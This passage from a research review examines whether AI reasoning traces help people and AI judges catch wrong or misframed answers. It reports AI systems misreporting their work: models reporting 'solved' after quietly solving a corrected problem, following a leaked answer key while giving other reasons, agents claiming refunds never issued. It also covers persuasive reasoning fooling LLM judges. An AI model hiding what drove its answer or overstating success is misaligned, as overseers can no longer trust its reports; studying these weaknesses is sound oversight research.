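A larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), produced less favourable results for full traces. Its 559 participants answered ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with a chatbot beside the questions. They had to consult the chatbot at least once per problem but gave their own answers. The researchers chose problems that the AI got right only half the time.

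| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Extra confidence when right (0 to 100 scale) | 6.5 | 4.7 | 6.2 |

People who saw the full trace solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups. The researchers had predicted that showing reasoning in any form would improve scores. Both trace formats made people trust the AI more and find it more interesting and enjoyable.

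Every group overestimated its score by around two problems, even though participants had been told they would earn a small bonus for an exact estimate. The overestimate was largest with the full trace, because that group scored lower than the answer-only group but gave almost the same estimate (7.91 compared with 7.92).

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistook a pleasant interaction for evidence that they were doing well. Participants who rated the chatbot as more enjoyable did overestimate more, and trust no longer predicted overestimation once the analysis accounted for enjoyment. But trust and enjoyment were closely related, and the researchers measured both after the task, so it is hard to say which caused what.

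The result for full traces has a more serious weakness. GPT-5's trace is hidden, so the full-trace group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5. Each model got five of the ten problems right, but one may have written more clearly or persuasively than the other. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer. The researchers intended this to make people think first, which should have improved their scores, but some may have skipped the answer and guessed it from the trace.

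The comparison between summaries and answers alone is much cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by about a fifth of a point and left scores essentially unchanged. This comparison is the most relevant to the big American products, and it suggests that summaries make people trust the AI more without helping them use it better.

Participants' own accounts help explain the scores. In the full-trace group, 35.3% described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. Another 20.8% said they worked out their own answer, then compared it with the model's, compared with 28.6% in the summary group. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the text a burden, and one person asked the model to "dumb it down". Participants gave these accounts afterwards, and the differences between the groups are modest.

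Copying the AI every time would have given a score of 5.00, so the full-trace group's 5.46 is consistent with people relying on it more. A lower score could also come from rejecting good advice. Fernandes and colleagues do not report separately how often people followed right and wrong answers, so d′ can't be calculated.

Apart from the difference in models, traces may have hurt people in the LSAT study but not in the exam study because the LSAT participants could solve many of the problems themselves. Even the answer-only group outscored the AI by more than one problem. A long trace could have displaced some of their useful thinking, whereas most people judging the engineering questions had little of it to displace. The poor results for people who already knew the answer to an exam question fit this explanation, but that group was small.

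### Confident wording

R1's traces contain a good deal of doubt. The one that Palod and colleagues print in full includes a question about whether a rule is "always valid" and, later, a warning that "we must be cautious". Its summary omits this hesitation and wrongly describes the whole expression as symmetric, when the trace describes only one part that way. Summaries may therefore change how certain the reasoning sounds as well as how long it is, and two other studies show that this can affect readers.

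In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check factual claims using a model's answer and its reasoning. The reasoning either was sound or contained a planted error, and it sometimes ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the model expressed certainty, 91% when it expressed neither certainty nor doubt, and 84% when it expressed doubt. The added sentence thus affected acceptance slightly more than the correctness of the reasoning did, even though the researchers attached it equally to sound and flawed reasoning.

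This doesn't mean that flawed reasoning led people to accept wrong answers. In the printed example, the model correctly says that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning begins by placing Miami in California. Someone who rejected the answer because of that reasoning would have been wrong. The study also had no group that saw answers without reasoning, so it can't show whether providing reasoning helps.

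In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one picture of a social situation, with a model's reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They also varied the tone by swapping in words such as "might" or "definitely".

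Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. But these averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was intact and reporting an error was a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, rather than worse at finding them.

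The type of error mattered more. The table shows how often people said the reasoning contained an error, split by whether the verdict matched the benchmark's label.

| Reasoning | Error reported, right verdict | Error reported, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People were much worse at noticing omissions than false or inconsistent statements. The clinic's 20% presents a similar difficulty, because the model never made a distinction it needed to make. But the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have noticed the missing step and thought it too obvious to need stating. Participants were asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and not everyone would count an omission as one.

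### Whether any of the wrong answers were misframed

Some of R1's wrong answers to the exam questions may have been misframed, but Palod and colleagues did not classify them, and the only worked example in their appendices is a correct answer. That example still shows how a misframed answer could arise. The question asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, which is π²/4 − 2, or about 0.47. A model that overlooked the denominator could correctly integrate x² cos x over the same range and get π²/2 − 4, or about 0.93, exactly twice the right answer.

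In this case the model could have noticed its error, because 0.93 is not one of the four options. Multiple-choice questions expose some misframed answers in this way, unless the examiners have included the result of a common misreading as an option. This check isn't available for the exam questions that ask for a number without offering options.

The LSAT problems would be a good place to look for misframing. Fernandes and colleagues print one that asks which statement most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. A model could easily look for a statement on the same subject instead of one with the same structure. But the researchers don't include the AI's answer to this example, and they did not categorize the errors.

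Sun and colleagues planted factual and logical flaws, so their study wasn't designed to test misframing. One participant still said that seeing the reasoning confirmed that the model was "thinking about the question wrong and missing things". Ideally, a trace would help readers in this way, but we can't tell from one remark how often it does.

In these studies, the closest case to a misframed answer is in the experiment by Park and colleagues, which paired intact reasoning with a wrong verdict. Only 27% of people said the reasoning contained an error, but most did not accept the verdict. Average agreement with it was 2.54 out of 7, compared with 5.86 when the verdict was right. People could form their own moral view of the picture, so they had grounds to reject the verdict without finding an error in the reasoning. The clinic manager, by contrast, asked because they had no independent view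 of whether waits went up or down.

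## Whether the trace reveals the changed problem and readers find it

The best argument for showing traces is that a line such as "average over all 100 patients" could reveal that the model answered the wrong problem. This only works if the change of problem appears in the trace and the reader notices it.

A model sometimes detects that it is departing from the request, and its trace can then include an explicit statement of the change. If the model has misread the question, the trace will contain no such statement, and the reader has to infer the change from a restatement of the question or from the figures the model used. Most of the research concerns changes that a model could state, because those are easier to measure.

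### Impossible engineering problems

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair contained a sound problem and a version made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption, such as a load greater than the beam could carry. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

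One pair concerns a beam resting on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. Under the stated loads, the left end of the beam lifts by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that end moving down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 pointed it out too, but set the gauge reading aside, solved the rest and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as proof that the beam had stayed on the bed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the reading.

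The table shows what happened with the impossible problems. The first column of figures combines Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.

| | Three recent Claude models | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible problems | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Rejected | 78 | 7 | 3 |
| Stated the flaw but reported "solved" | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Checked and drew the wrong conclusion | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| No check in the reply | 0 | 9 | 5 |
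| No usable answer | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Three other models, including GPT-6-Astra, rejected all 30. The three recent Claude models missed 12 between them, and all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of these, the numbers fitted a corrected version of the problem, so the model had solved that version instead of the one it was given and had disclosed the change.

A sensible engineer might set the gauge aside, but if the gauge is right and the description of the bed is wrong, the model's answer doesn't apply to the real beam. The engineer needs to know about the substitution to decide which to trust, and could learn of it by reading the whole reply. Anyone who looked only at the status would see "solved". Six of the 11 corrections appeared in a short "reason" field next to the numbers, and the other five only in the surrounding prose.

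These disclosures were in the visible replies, where the models had to write out their calculations. A reader can therefore sometimes learn about a changed problem without a trace. Yang and Wang did not examine the hidden thinking, so the study doesn't show whether a trace would have revealed more.

On 20 simpler textbook problems with a flaw, however, the same three models missed 23 out of 60, and only 11 of those replies stated the flaw. Eight of the 12 misses on the harder problems involved the beam and gauge, where the correction is easy. AI raters, not engineers, judged whether replies stated a flaw, although Yang and Wang separately checked whether the numbers fitted a corrected problem.

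The rejection rate was also unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs, then 12 in a later one. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the service had changed or the model varied that much, and nobody classified the later replies by whether they stated the flaw.

The answer format had a large effect. In a retest of four models, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 then each rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12 and nine respectively. Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in many of its earlier misses, so the new field may have prompted it to look for flaws as well as report them. But three of the four models solved fewer of the sound problems in this format. Opus 4.8 solved 19, down from 24, and rejected two as flawed.

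### Hints that sway the answer

Research on faithfulness addresses the similar question of how far a trace reflects what determined the answer. Researchers can't easily observe this directly, so they look for inconsistencies in behaviour, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. A common method is to add a hint to the prompt, find the cases where it changed the answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint.

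Turpin and colleagues introduced a version of this method in 2023, biasing prompts by, for instance, attributing an answer to an authority figure. They found that models followed such cues without mentioning them in their explanations. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that swayed it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes both studies and reports acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9% for 12 models with downloadable weights. The rates depend partly on how cases are classified, as three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

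In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) looked at where the acknowledgement appears, using the same 12 models and 498 multiple-choice questions from two academic benchmarks. The misleading hints included a professor's opinion and a supposedly leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong option the hint pointed to.

| Where the response mentioned the hint | Share |
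|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A reader with only the answer could find a mention in about 33% of these cases, while one who also had the thinking text could find a mention in about 88%. This is strong evidence for the first condition, at least for influences as obvious as a hint in the prompt.

Some of these answers were close to misframed, because the model was asked which option was correct and in effect worked out which option was in the answer key. Qwen3.5-27B wrote in one answer that it had to select (D) to satisfy the grading system. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash argued for A in its thinking text, noted that the answer key had C and settled on C, but its visible answer was only "C".

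As the last example also shows, the 55.4% figure partly measures how briefly the models answered, because a one-letter answer leaves out every reason, good or bad. The rate of thinking-only mentions ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and one-letter answers made up most of the cases in the models with the highest rates.

Young also detected mentions by searching for keywords, which misses paraphrases. Some keywords, such as "pattern" and "source", could easily appear in a long thinking text without referring to the hint. The 88% may therefore be too high or too low. About 6.5% of responses hit a length limit, which may have cut some off before they mentioned the hint.

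It is more worrying when the answer gives a different argument from the thinking text. On a medical question, DeepSeek R1's thinking text gave a reason for option B, but the visible answer was D, supported by an argument about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the thinking text. An evaluator who saw only the answer would have checked a justification that played no visible part in the choice. Young found such cases by closely reading about 60 responses and gives no rate for them.

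Even a full trace may not have determined the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced small models' written reasoning with ellipses. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, at most 20% of the answers changed. If a model would give the same answer without the text, the text may be a poor guide to which problem it solved. Reasoning models' traces are more faithful, but not entirely so, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*.

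### Misreadings that nobody has flagged

A hint or an impossible gauge reading gives the model something specific to mention, but many misframed answers arise because the model simply settles on one meaning of a request. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but almost always answered such questions without expressing any doubt about their meaning. Likewise, a model might be able to explain that a "wait" could start at the clinic's door or its registration desk, yet report a single average without mentioning the ambiguity.

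*ClarEval* (2026) describes the same behaviour in AI agents that write code. When given a single vague instruction, the agents most commonly failed by picking a likely meaning and starting to build. An agent told to "clean up" some data might delete every row with a missing value. In another type of failure, the agent invented a condition and wrote, for example, "I will assume the data is sorted". *ClarEval* counts both as failures because the agent should have asked. But the stated assumption is much better for a user checking the result, who can see it and object.

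Even a faithful trace can't contain an explicit statement of a misreading that the model hasn't detected, but it can contain evidence of one. A proof about convolution has to use one definition or the other, so a mathematician who knew which one Erdős meant could usually tell from the proof that Aletheia had used the wrong one. The reader has to notice the relevant line and compare it with the intended problem.

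In Park and colleagues' experiment with moral judgements, people who missed a planted error of any type rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, almost the same as the 3.23 from people who saw intact reasoning. Those who caught an error rated it at 1.99. Low trust may have made people look harder for errors, so finding the error may not explain the whole difference. Still, a flaw in the trace seems to do little to lower trust when readers don't notice it.

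Omissions, which people in that experiment noticed least often, are also common in practice. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify errors in explanations from six models, missing steps were the most common error for every model.

### Finding a planted error

The best evidence that readers can find a problem in a trace comes from Lim and colleagues, whose participants located 95.5% of planted errors in plain step-by-step traces. Their appendix gives the underlying counts for all six formats.

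| Format | Noticed an error | Located the faulty step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Plain step by step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Subproblems solved in turn | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| Template from earlier problems | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

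The location rates leave out responses that did not name a step. When those responses are included, participants found the faulty step in 87.5% of plain traces with errors and 50% of plan-then-solve traces with errors, out of 24 of each.

These percentages come from small samples. The rough 95% range is 78% to 99% for the plain format's 95.5%, and 37% to 76% for the plan-then-solve format's 57.1%. The difference between the two is probably real. The template format's 52.2% is harder to compare with the plain format's result because some of its planted errors were in factual questions, while the plain format's were all in arithmetic and logic problems.

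Participants noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of cases whatever the format, including direct answers. Combined with the false alarms, those rates give a d′ between 2.2 and 2.9, with the highest value for direct answers. A plain trace seems to have helped people locate errors, but there is no sign that it helped them notice that there was an error, which is the main difficulty with a misframed answer.

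But the design may have hidden a benefit of visible reasoning. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, in random order, with errors in only some of them. Someone who had already read a correct solution could use it to catch a wrong direct answer, which could have raised the detection rate for every format. An evaluator with a single AI answer wouldn't have that help.

Wrong premises are closer to misframing than wrong calculations are, but Lim and colleagues do not report separately how often people found each. They asked participants who named a step what was wrong with it, and only 43 of the 109 who had found the right step also chose the right type of error. The figure was 10 of 21 for plain traces and none of 12 for the plan-then-solve format. The labels may have been confusing, since a wrong number can look like a bad assumption or a miscalculation. But the distinction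 matters, because someone who mistakes a wrong premise for a calculation error may redo the arithmetic and keep the premise.

In another task, between 45% and 64% of responses named a shift of approach. These figures don't measure how often participants were right, because the researchers had no list of correct answers, and "None" would have been right for a trace that kept to one approach. Participants also agreed only weakly about which step mattered most for the final answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If readers differ that much about which step matters, many could miss the step where the problem changed.

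The setting was favourable too. The researchers recruited participants through announcements in one researcher's classes and gave them problems short enough to solve themselves. They also asked participants to identify any faulty step. People deciding whether to accept an answer, such as those who judged the exam problems, aren't asked to do that.

Participants also rated whether they would verify correct solutions before using them, from 1 (definitely) to 5 (would not). Direct answers averaged 1.84, plain traces 2.44 and the plan-then-solve format 2.64, so people were somewhat less inclined to check an answer elsewhere after seeing the working. That is reasonable if they have just checked the working themselves, but an outside check may be the only way to catch an answer to the wrong problem.

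### Four steps or four thousand tokens

The solutions in that experiment averaged fewer than four steps, whereas the thinking text in Young's study of where hints appear typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). The statement that reveals a changed problem may be a single sentence somewhere in the middle.

In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users who looked for errors in model reasoning complained that long traces were repetitive and poorly organised. Corrections and abrupt jumps made it hard for them to connect a conclusion with its premises. Some users first checked whether the model's plan was reasonable, some looked at key assumptions, and others looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Checking the plan or assumptions first seems most promising for catching an answer to the wrong problem, since the trace may show no sign of struggle.

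Traces are also harder to interpret when the model corrects itself. It may consider two readings of a question, reject the right one and later return to it, so a reader who finds the correct restatement still has to work out which reading the final answer used. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested a related skill. Participants read a model's reasoning up to a certain step, then chose which of four earlier steps would, if removed, have changed that step. The study concluded, as its title says, that people perceive wrong narratives in these texts. A reader could therefore see the right problem near the top of a trace and wrongly assume that the answer depended on it.

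Young's figures give a rough idea of how much the benefit of showing the thinking text depends on the reader. If readers noticed every mention of a hint in the answer and half of those that appear only in the thinking text, showing that text would raise the share of swayed answers they could recognise from about 33% to 61%. If they noticed only a tenth of the mentions found only in the thinking text, the share would rise to just 38%. Nobody seems to have measured what proportion readers notice in traces of realistic length, either for hints or for misframed answers.

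## AI judges shown the reasoning behind an answer

A language model can read a long trace to the end, which many people won't do. Developers use LLM judges to grade far more answers than people could, so it matters whether these judges make better use of the reasoning than people do. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge the same answers with and without the reasoning. With it, the weaker judges accepted more wrong answers. The stronger judges often accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more correct ones.

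### The same answers, judged twice

The answers came from three sizes of the Qwen3 model and from DeepSeek-V3.1. Tu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of four sets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (facts that have to be combined), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). They report MATH-500 results only for Qwen3-8B's answers, and results for DeepSeek-V3.1's answers only on Natural Questions and GSM8K. Of the ten judges, all old by the standards of late 2026, they class DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong and the other seven, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 families, as weak.

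The judges had no reference answer. They could reply only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct, or "uncertain" if they were not. An "uncertain" counts as a rejection here, though it may reflect only mild doubt.

The paper's "overconfidence" is the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, so dividing it by the share that were wrong gives the false acceptance rate. Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of the Natural Questions correctly, which leaves 76.8% wrong. When the same model judged those answers without seeing the reasoning, its overconfidence was 38.2%, so it accepted 38.2 / 76.8, or about 50%, of the wrong ones. The table gives the converted rates for five of the judges, with d′ calculated from them.

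| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without → with | d′, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 1.54 → 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

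All seven weak judges accepted wrong answers more often when they saw the reasoning, by 6 to 38 percentage points. People judging exam problems had shown no such increase when they saw a full trace.

Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% when it saw the reasoning, and Tu and colleagues think that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors. But more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so any judge would have scored better by rejecting more answers. Claude also rejected more of the right answers, 44% compared with about 9% before. If half the answers had been right and Claude had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, seeing the reasoning would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%.

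The reasoning mostly seems to have made Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 stricter, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their d′ values fell slightly, but only 116 of the answers were right, so those falls could easily be due to chance. The larger fall for GLM-4-Z1-32B probably was not due to chance.

### "21 Guns" and Toyota

One question was who the girl is in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The reference answer is Lisa Stelly, but Qwen3-8B's answer was Amanda Kessel. Its reasoning first places the song on the album *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*. It then suggests that the girl was a fan, gives a name and adds that she was the girlfriend of a band member's friend. Tu and colleagues use this example to illustrate how reasoning can mislead weak judges by staying coherent after an early mistake.

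A misframed answer also follows sensibly from a bad start. But the "21 Guns" trace addresses the right question and its first step is false, so a judge that knows Green Day's albums can catch the mistake without rereading the question. The trace behind the clinic's 20% contains no false statement for a well-informed judge to find.

Their other example is closer to misframing. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958, while the reference answer is 1957. In its reasoning, the model dated the first sale and the first dealership to 1958, but also mentioned that "some sources might mention 1957 for the initial import". So it had considered two meanings of "come to" and chosen the one that didn't match the reference. A judge that saw only "1958" would have no sign of that choice, while one that also saw the reasoning could at least consider which meaning the user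 intended.

### Reasoning from a stronger model

The strong judges were much less resistant when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning. This test included six of the ten judges, and all six accepted far more wrong answers on Natural Questions when they saw the reasoning.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% |
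| GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% |

Claude accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Both Claude and GPT-4o lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their d′, which measures this ability separately from leniency, fell from about 2.6 to 0.4 for Claude and from 2.5 to 0.7 for GPT-4o.

Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. Its wrong answers don't seem to have been especially convincing on their own, because without the reasoning Claude accepted only 12% of them, compared with 29% of Qwen3-8B's. The two sets of questions may have differed, though. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions ranges from 23.2% to 44.8% across the paper's experiments, so comparisons between the two generators are less reliable than comparisons of the same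 generator's answers with and without reasoning.

On the school word problems, GPT-4o accepted 16 of DeepSeek-V3.1's 22 wrong answers when shown the same reasoning, up from five without it. Its overall accuracy still rose from 66.4% to 95.0%. That rise is misleading because DeepSeek-V3.1 had solved 95.6% of the problems, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done slightly better.

### Irrelevant and false sentences

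To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues altered Qwen3-8B's reasoning on Natural Questions. They first disrupted its fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Then they made some of the statements false, for example by saying that the orbit takes 100 days.

GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 18.4% when the true statements came at the beginning, and 39.2% when they came at the end. Making one of the opening statements false lowered the rate from 18.4% to 13.4%, but with all four false it was 23.4%, so more false statements did not reliably lead to more rejections.

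These are acceptance rates for right and wrong answers together, so they don't show whether judgement improved. DeepSeek-V3.1's judgement clearly became useless when the irrelevant statements about bones and oceans came first. It accepted only 1% of answers, although 44.8% were right, so it must have rejected at least about 98% of the right ones.

Judges seem more likely to accept reasoning that is fluent or factually accurate, and the reasoning behind an answer to the wrong problem can be both. The judges reacted most to disruption at the beginning, which is mildly encouraging because that is where a model usually misreads the question. But a sentence about the Earth's orbit in the middle of a pop-music question is much easier to notice than a calculation that covers 100 patients instead of 40.

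### Whether newer judges do better

Tu and colleagues did not let the judges reason before giving their verdicts, which probably made the judges worse. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reasoned first were more accurate and less easily swayed by long-winded answers.

In a later experiment, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed 14 newer models a medical image, chart or other picture with a question and an answer. GPT-5.4 mini had written the answers, 96 wrong and 84 right, along with its reasoning. When the judges saw that reasoning, average acceptance rose from 58% to 71% for wrong answers and from 77% to 88% for right ones. Average d′, which measures how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, did not clearly change, so the reasoning mainly made the judges more willing to accept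 answers, much as Kim and colleagues found when people read explanations.

Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and accepted slightly fewer wrong answers when they saw the reasoning, though Luna became more accepting on a separate set of questions. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the 14 judges at answering the questions itself, but seeing the reasoning still raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 59% to 70%. Telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the problem first, gave limited and inconsistent protection.

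Cai and colleagues also swapped in reasoning from a different question in the same field. All 14 judges then rejected more answers, and the rejection rate for right answers rose by 31 points. So judges notice when the reasoning concerns another problem, much as Rogers and Norton's listeners were better at spotting a dodge when the answer was further off topic. Reasoning behind a misframed answer would be harder to catch, because it supports the answer given and concerns nearly the same question. A good next experiment would use reasoning about the same picture but a slightly different question.

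### Judging what an agent did

Judges of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, can often see the agent's actions and their results as well as its reasoning. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 931 records of agents using smartphone apps, which people had labelled as successes or failures. Adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy as a judge from 87.3% to 88.9%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B's stayed at 84.0%.

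Those small changes suggest that reasoning matters less when a judge can see what happened. But *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that reasoning text can sway judges of web agents even when the actions are unchanged. Judges also need the reasoning for some tasks. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges relied on it to locate the mistake in an agent's record.

Wang and colleagues examined the records that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, there were 78 such records, and 71 of them were failures that it had accepted. In 27 cases the judge had missed a condition in the task, such as that the user wanted the *nearest* car park. An agent that finds a car park further away has in effect solved a different problem, and the screenshots will show it succeeding at that problem. GPT-5-mini tended to make the opposite mistake, and 30 of its 48 such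 records were successes that it had rejected.

Other recent AI judges also tend to reject answers. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language models judged whether web agents had succeeded in 292 recorded attempts. The models saw the goal, the actions, short extracts of the agent's reasoning and the final page. They recognised only 35% to 65% of the successes. Of the attempts they accepted, 77% to 89% were successes, which implies that no model accepted more than about 9% of the failures. The study did not compare judges with and without the reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning made them stricter.

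Judges do much worse when an agent confidently reports something it hasn't done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gave five judges records from a simulated customer-service desk, where an agent might announce a refund it had never issued. The judges were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false claim of success as more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58 with the full record. Adding the full task specification raised its score to 0.63, and removing the agent's confident closing message instead raised it about as much, to 0.64.

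As judges improve, the agents they evaluate may improve too. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had models judge code changes by 35 coding agents and found that they accepted more of the failed changes from more capable agents. This resembles the results with DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, but persuasive reasoning can't be the cause here, because the judges saw only the code. The failed changes of more capable agents may look more like successful ones. In a separate randomised test, showing the judges the agent's final message had no detectable effect on how many failed changes they accepted.

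### What the judge is asked to check

The judge's instructions may matter as much as its ability. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied models' explanations for refusing a request. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's income is too low and their debts are too high. An explanation that mentions only the income is true, but an applicant who then gets a better-paid job will be refused again because of their debts.

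Three judges rated such explanations from 1 to 5. On whether the reasons were true, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5, and these ratings barely separated useful advice from useless advice (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). Ratings of whether changing exactly the facts mentioned would get the request approved separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. The judges gave both ratings in response to the same prompt, so the improvement didn't come from extra information.

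This is close to the difference between checking an answer's steps and checking which question it answers. It is probably the most hopeful result for catching misframed answers, because a strong judge could do very well when asked whether the answer served the person's purpose. But the prompt stated that purpose. A judge of the clinic's 20% figure would also need to know that the manager cared about patients who went home.

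Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, varied both what a judge saw and what it had to check. The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-14B, reviewed records of an agent working at a simulated support desk. Each faulty record was a copy of a correct one with a single fault added. In 200 of the faulty records, the fault did not change the agent's final reply, as when the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The judge's score was the share of faulty records it flagged minus the share of their correct originals it flagged.

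The judge needed to see the steps to detect these faults. With only the customer's request and the reply, it scored essentially zero. When it saw every step but was told to judge the reply, it scored 0.69. When it was told to check each step, it scored 1.00.

The same judge nearly always missed a different kind of fault, in which the steps were sound but the reply included an invented claim. One reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though the record mentioned no subscription. The judge found all six steps correct and reported no fault with 92% confidence. Across 50 such records, it scored only 0.18.

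The judge did about as badly (0.16) when it saw only the request and the reply, so its poor performance with the steps visible doesn't show that sound steps distract an evaluator. Seeing the steps didn't help it check the reply, but there is no sign that it made things worse. The result also rests on only four invented sentences and one small model. Mohammadi did not try giving the judge a separate instruction to compare the reply with the record.

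A judge can also stick too rigidly to the question as written. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models grade university mathematics, describes a problem that asked for a proof of a partly false statement. Some advanced models pointed out the mistake, and LLM judges marked them down for not proving what the problem asked. On another false statement, nearly every leading judge gave 0.9 or 1.0 out of 1 to "proofs" that human graders had scored zero. Neither way of grading would have helped with Erdős-75, where the mistake was in the published statement.

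Telling the judge to ignore the reasoning is one way to keep it from influencing a question check. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses a grading prompt that has a judge compare the statement a model proved with the original problem, and describes the proof as "irrelevant for your judgment". This is close to a pure question check, but the prompt allows a deduction only if the two statements directly contradict each other, and forbids deductions for reinterpreting a definition. A judge that followed it would therefore not have penalised Aletheia for proving a result about the wrong kind of convolution.

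## Training that rewards convincing the evaluator

Developers use evaluators' verdicts to check models and also to train them. If evaluators keep accepting a certain kind of wrong answer, the model may learn to produce more of it.

### How approval can select persuasive errors

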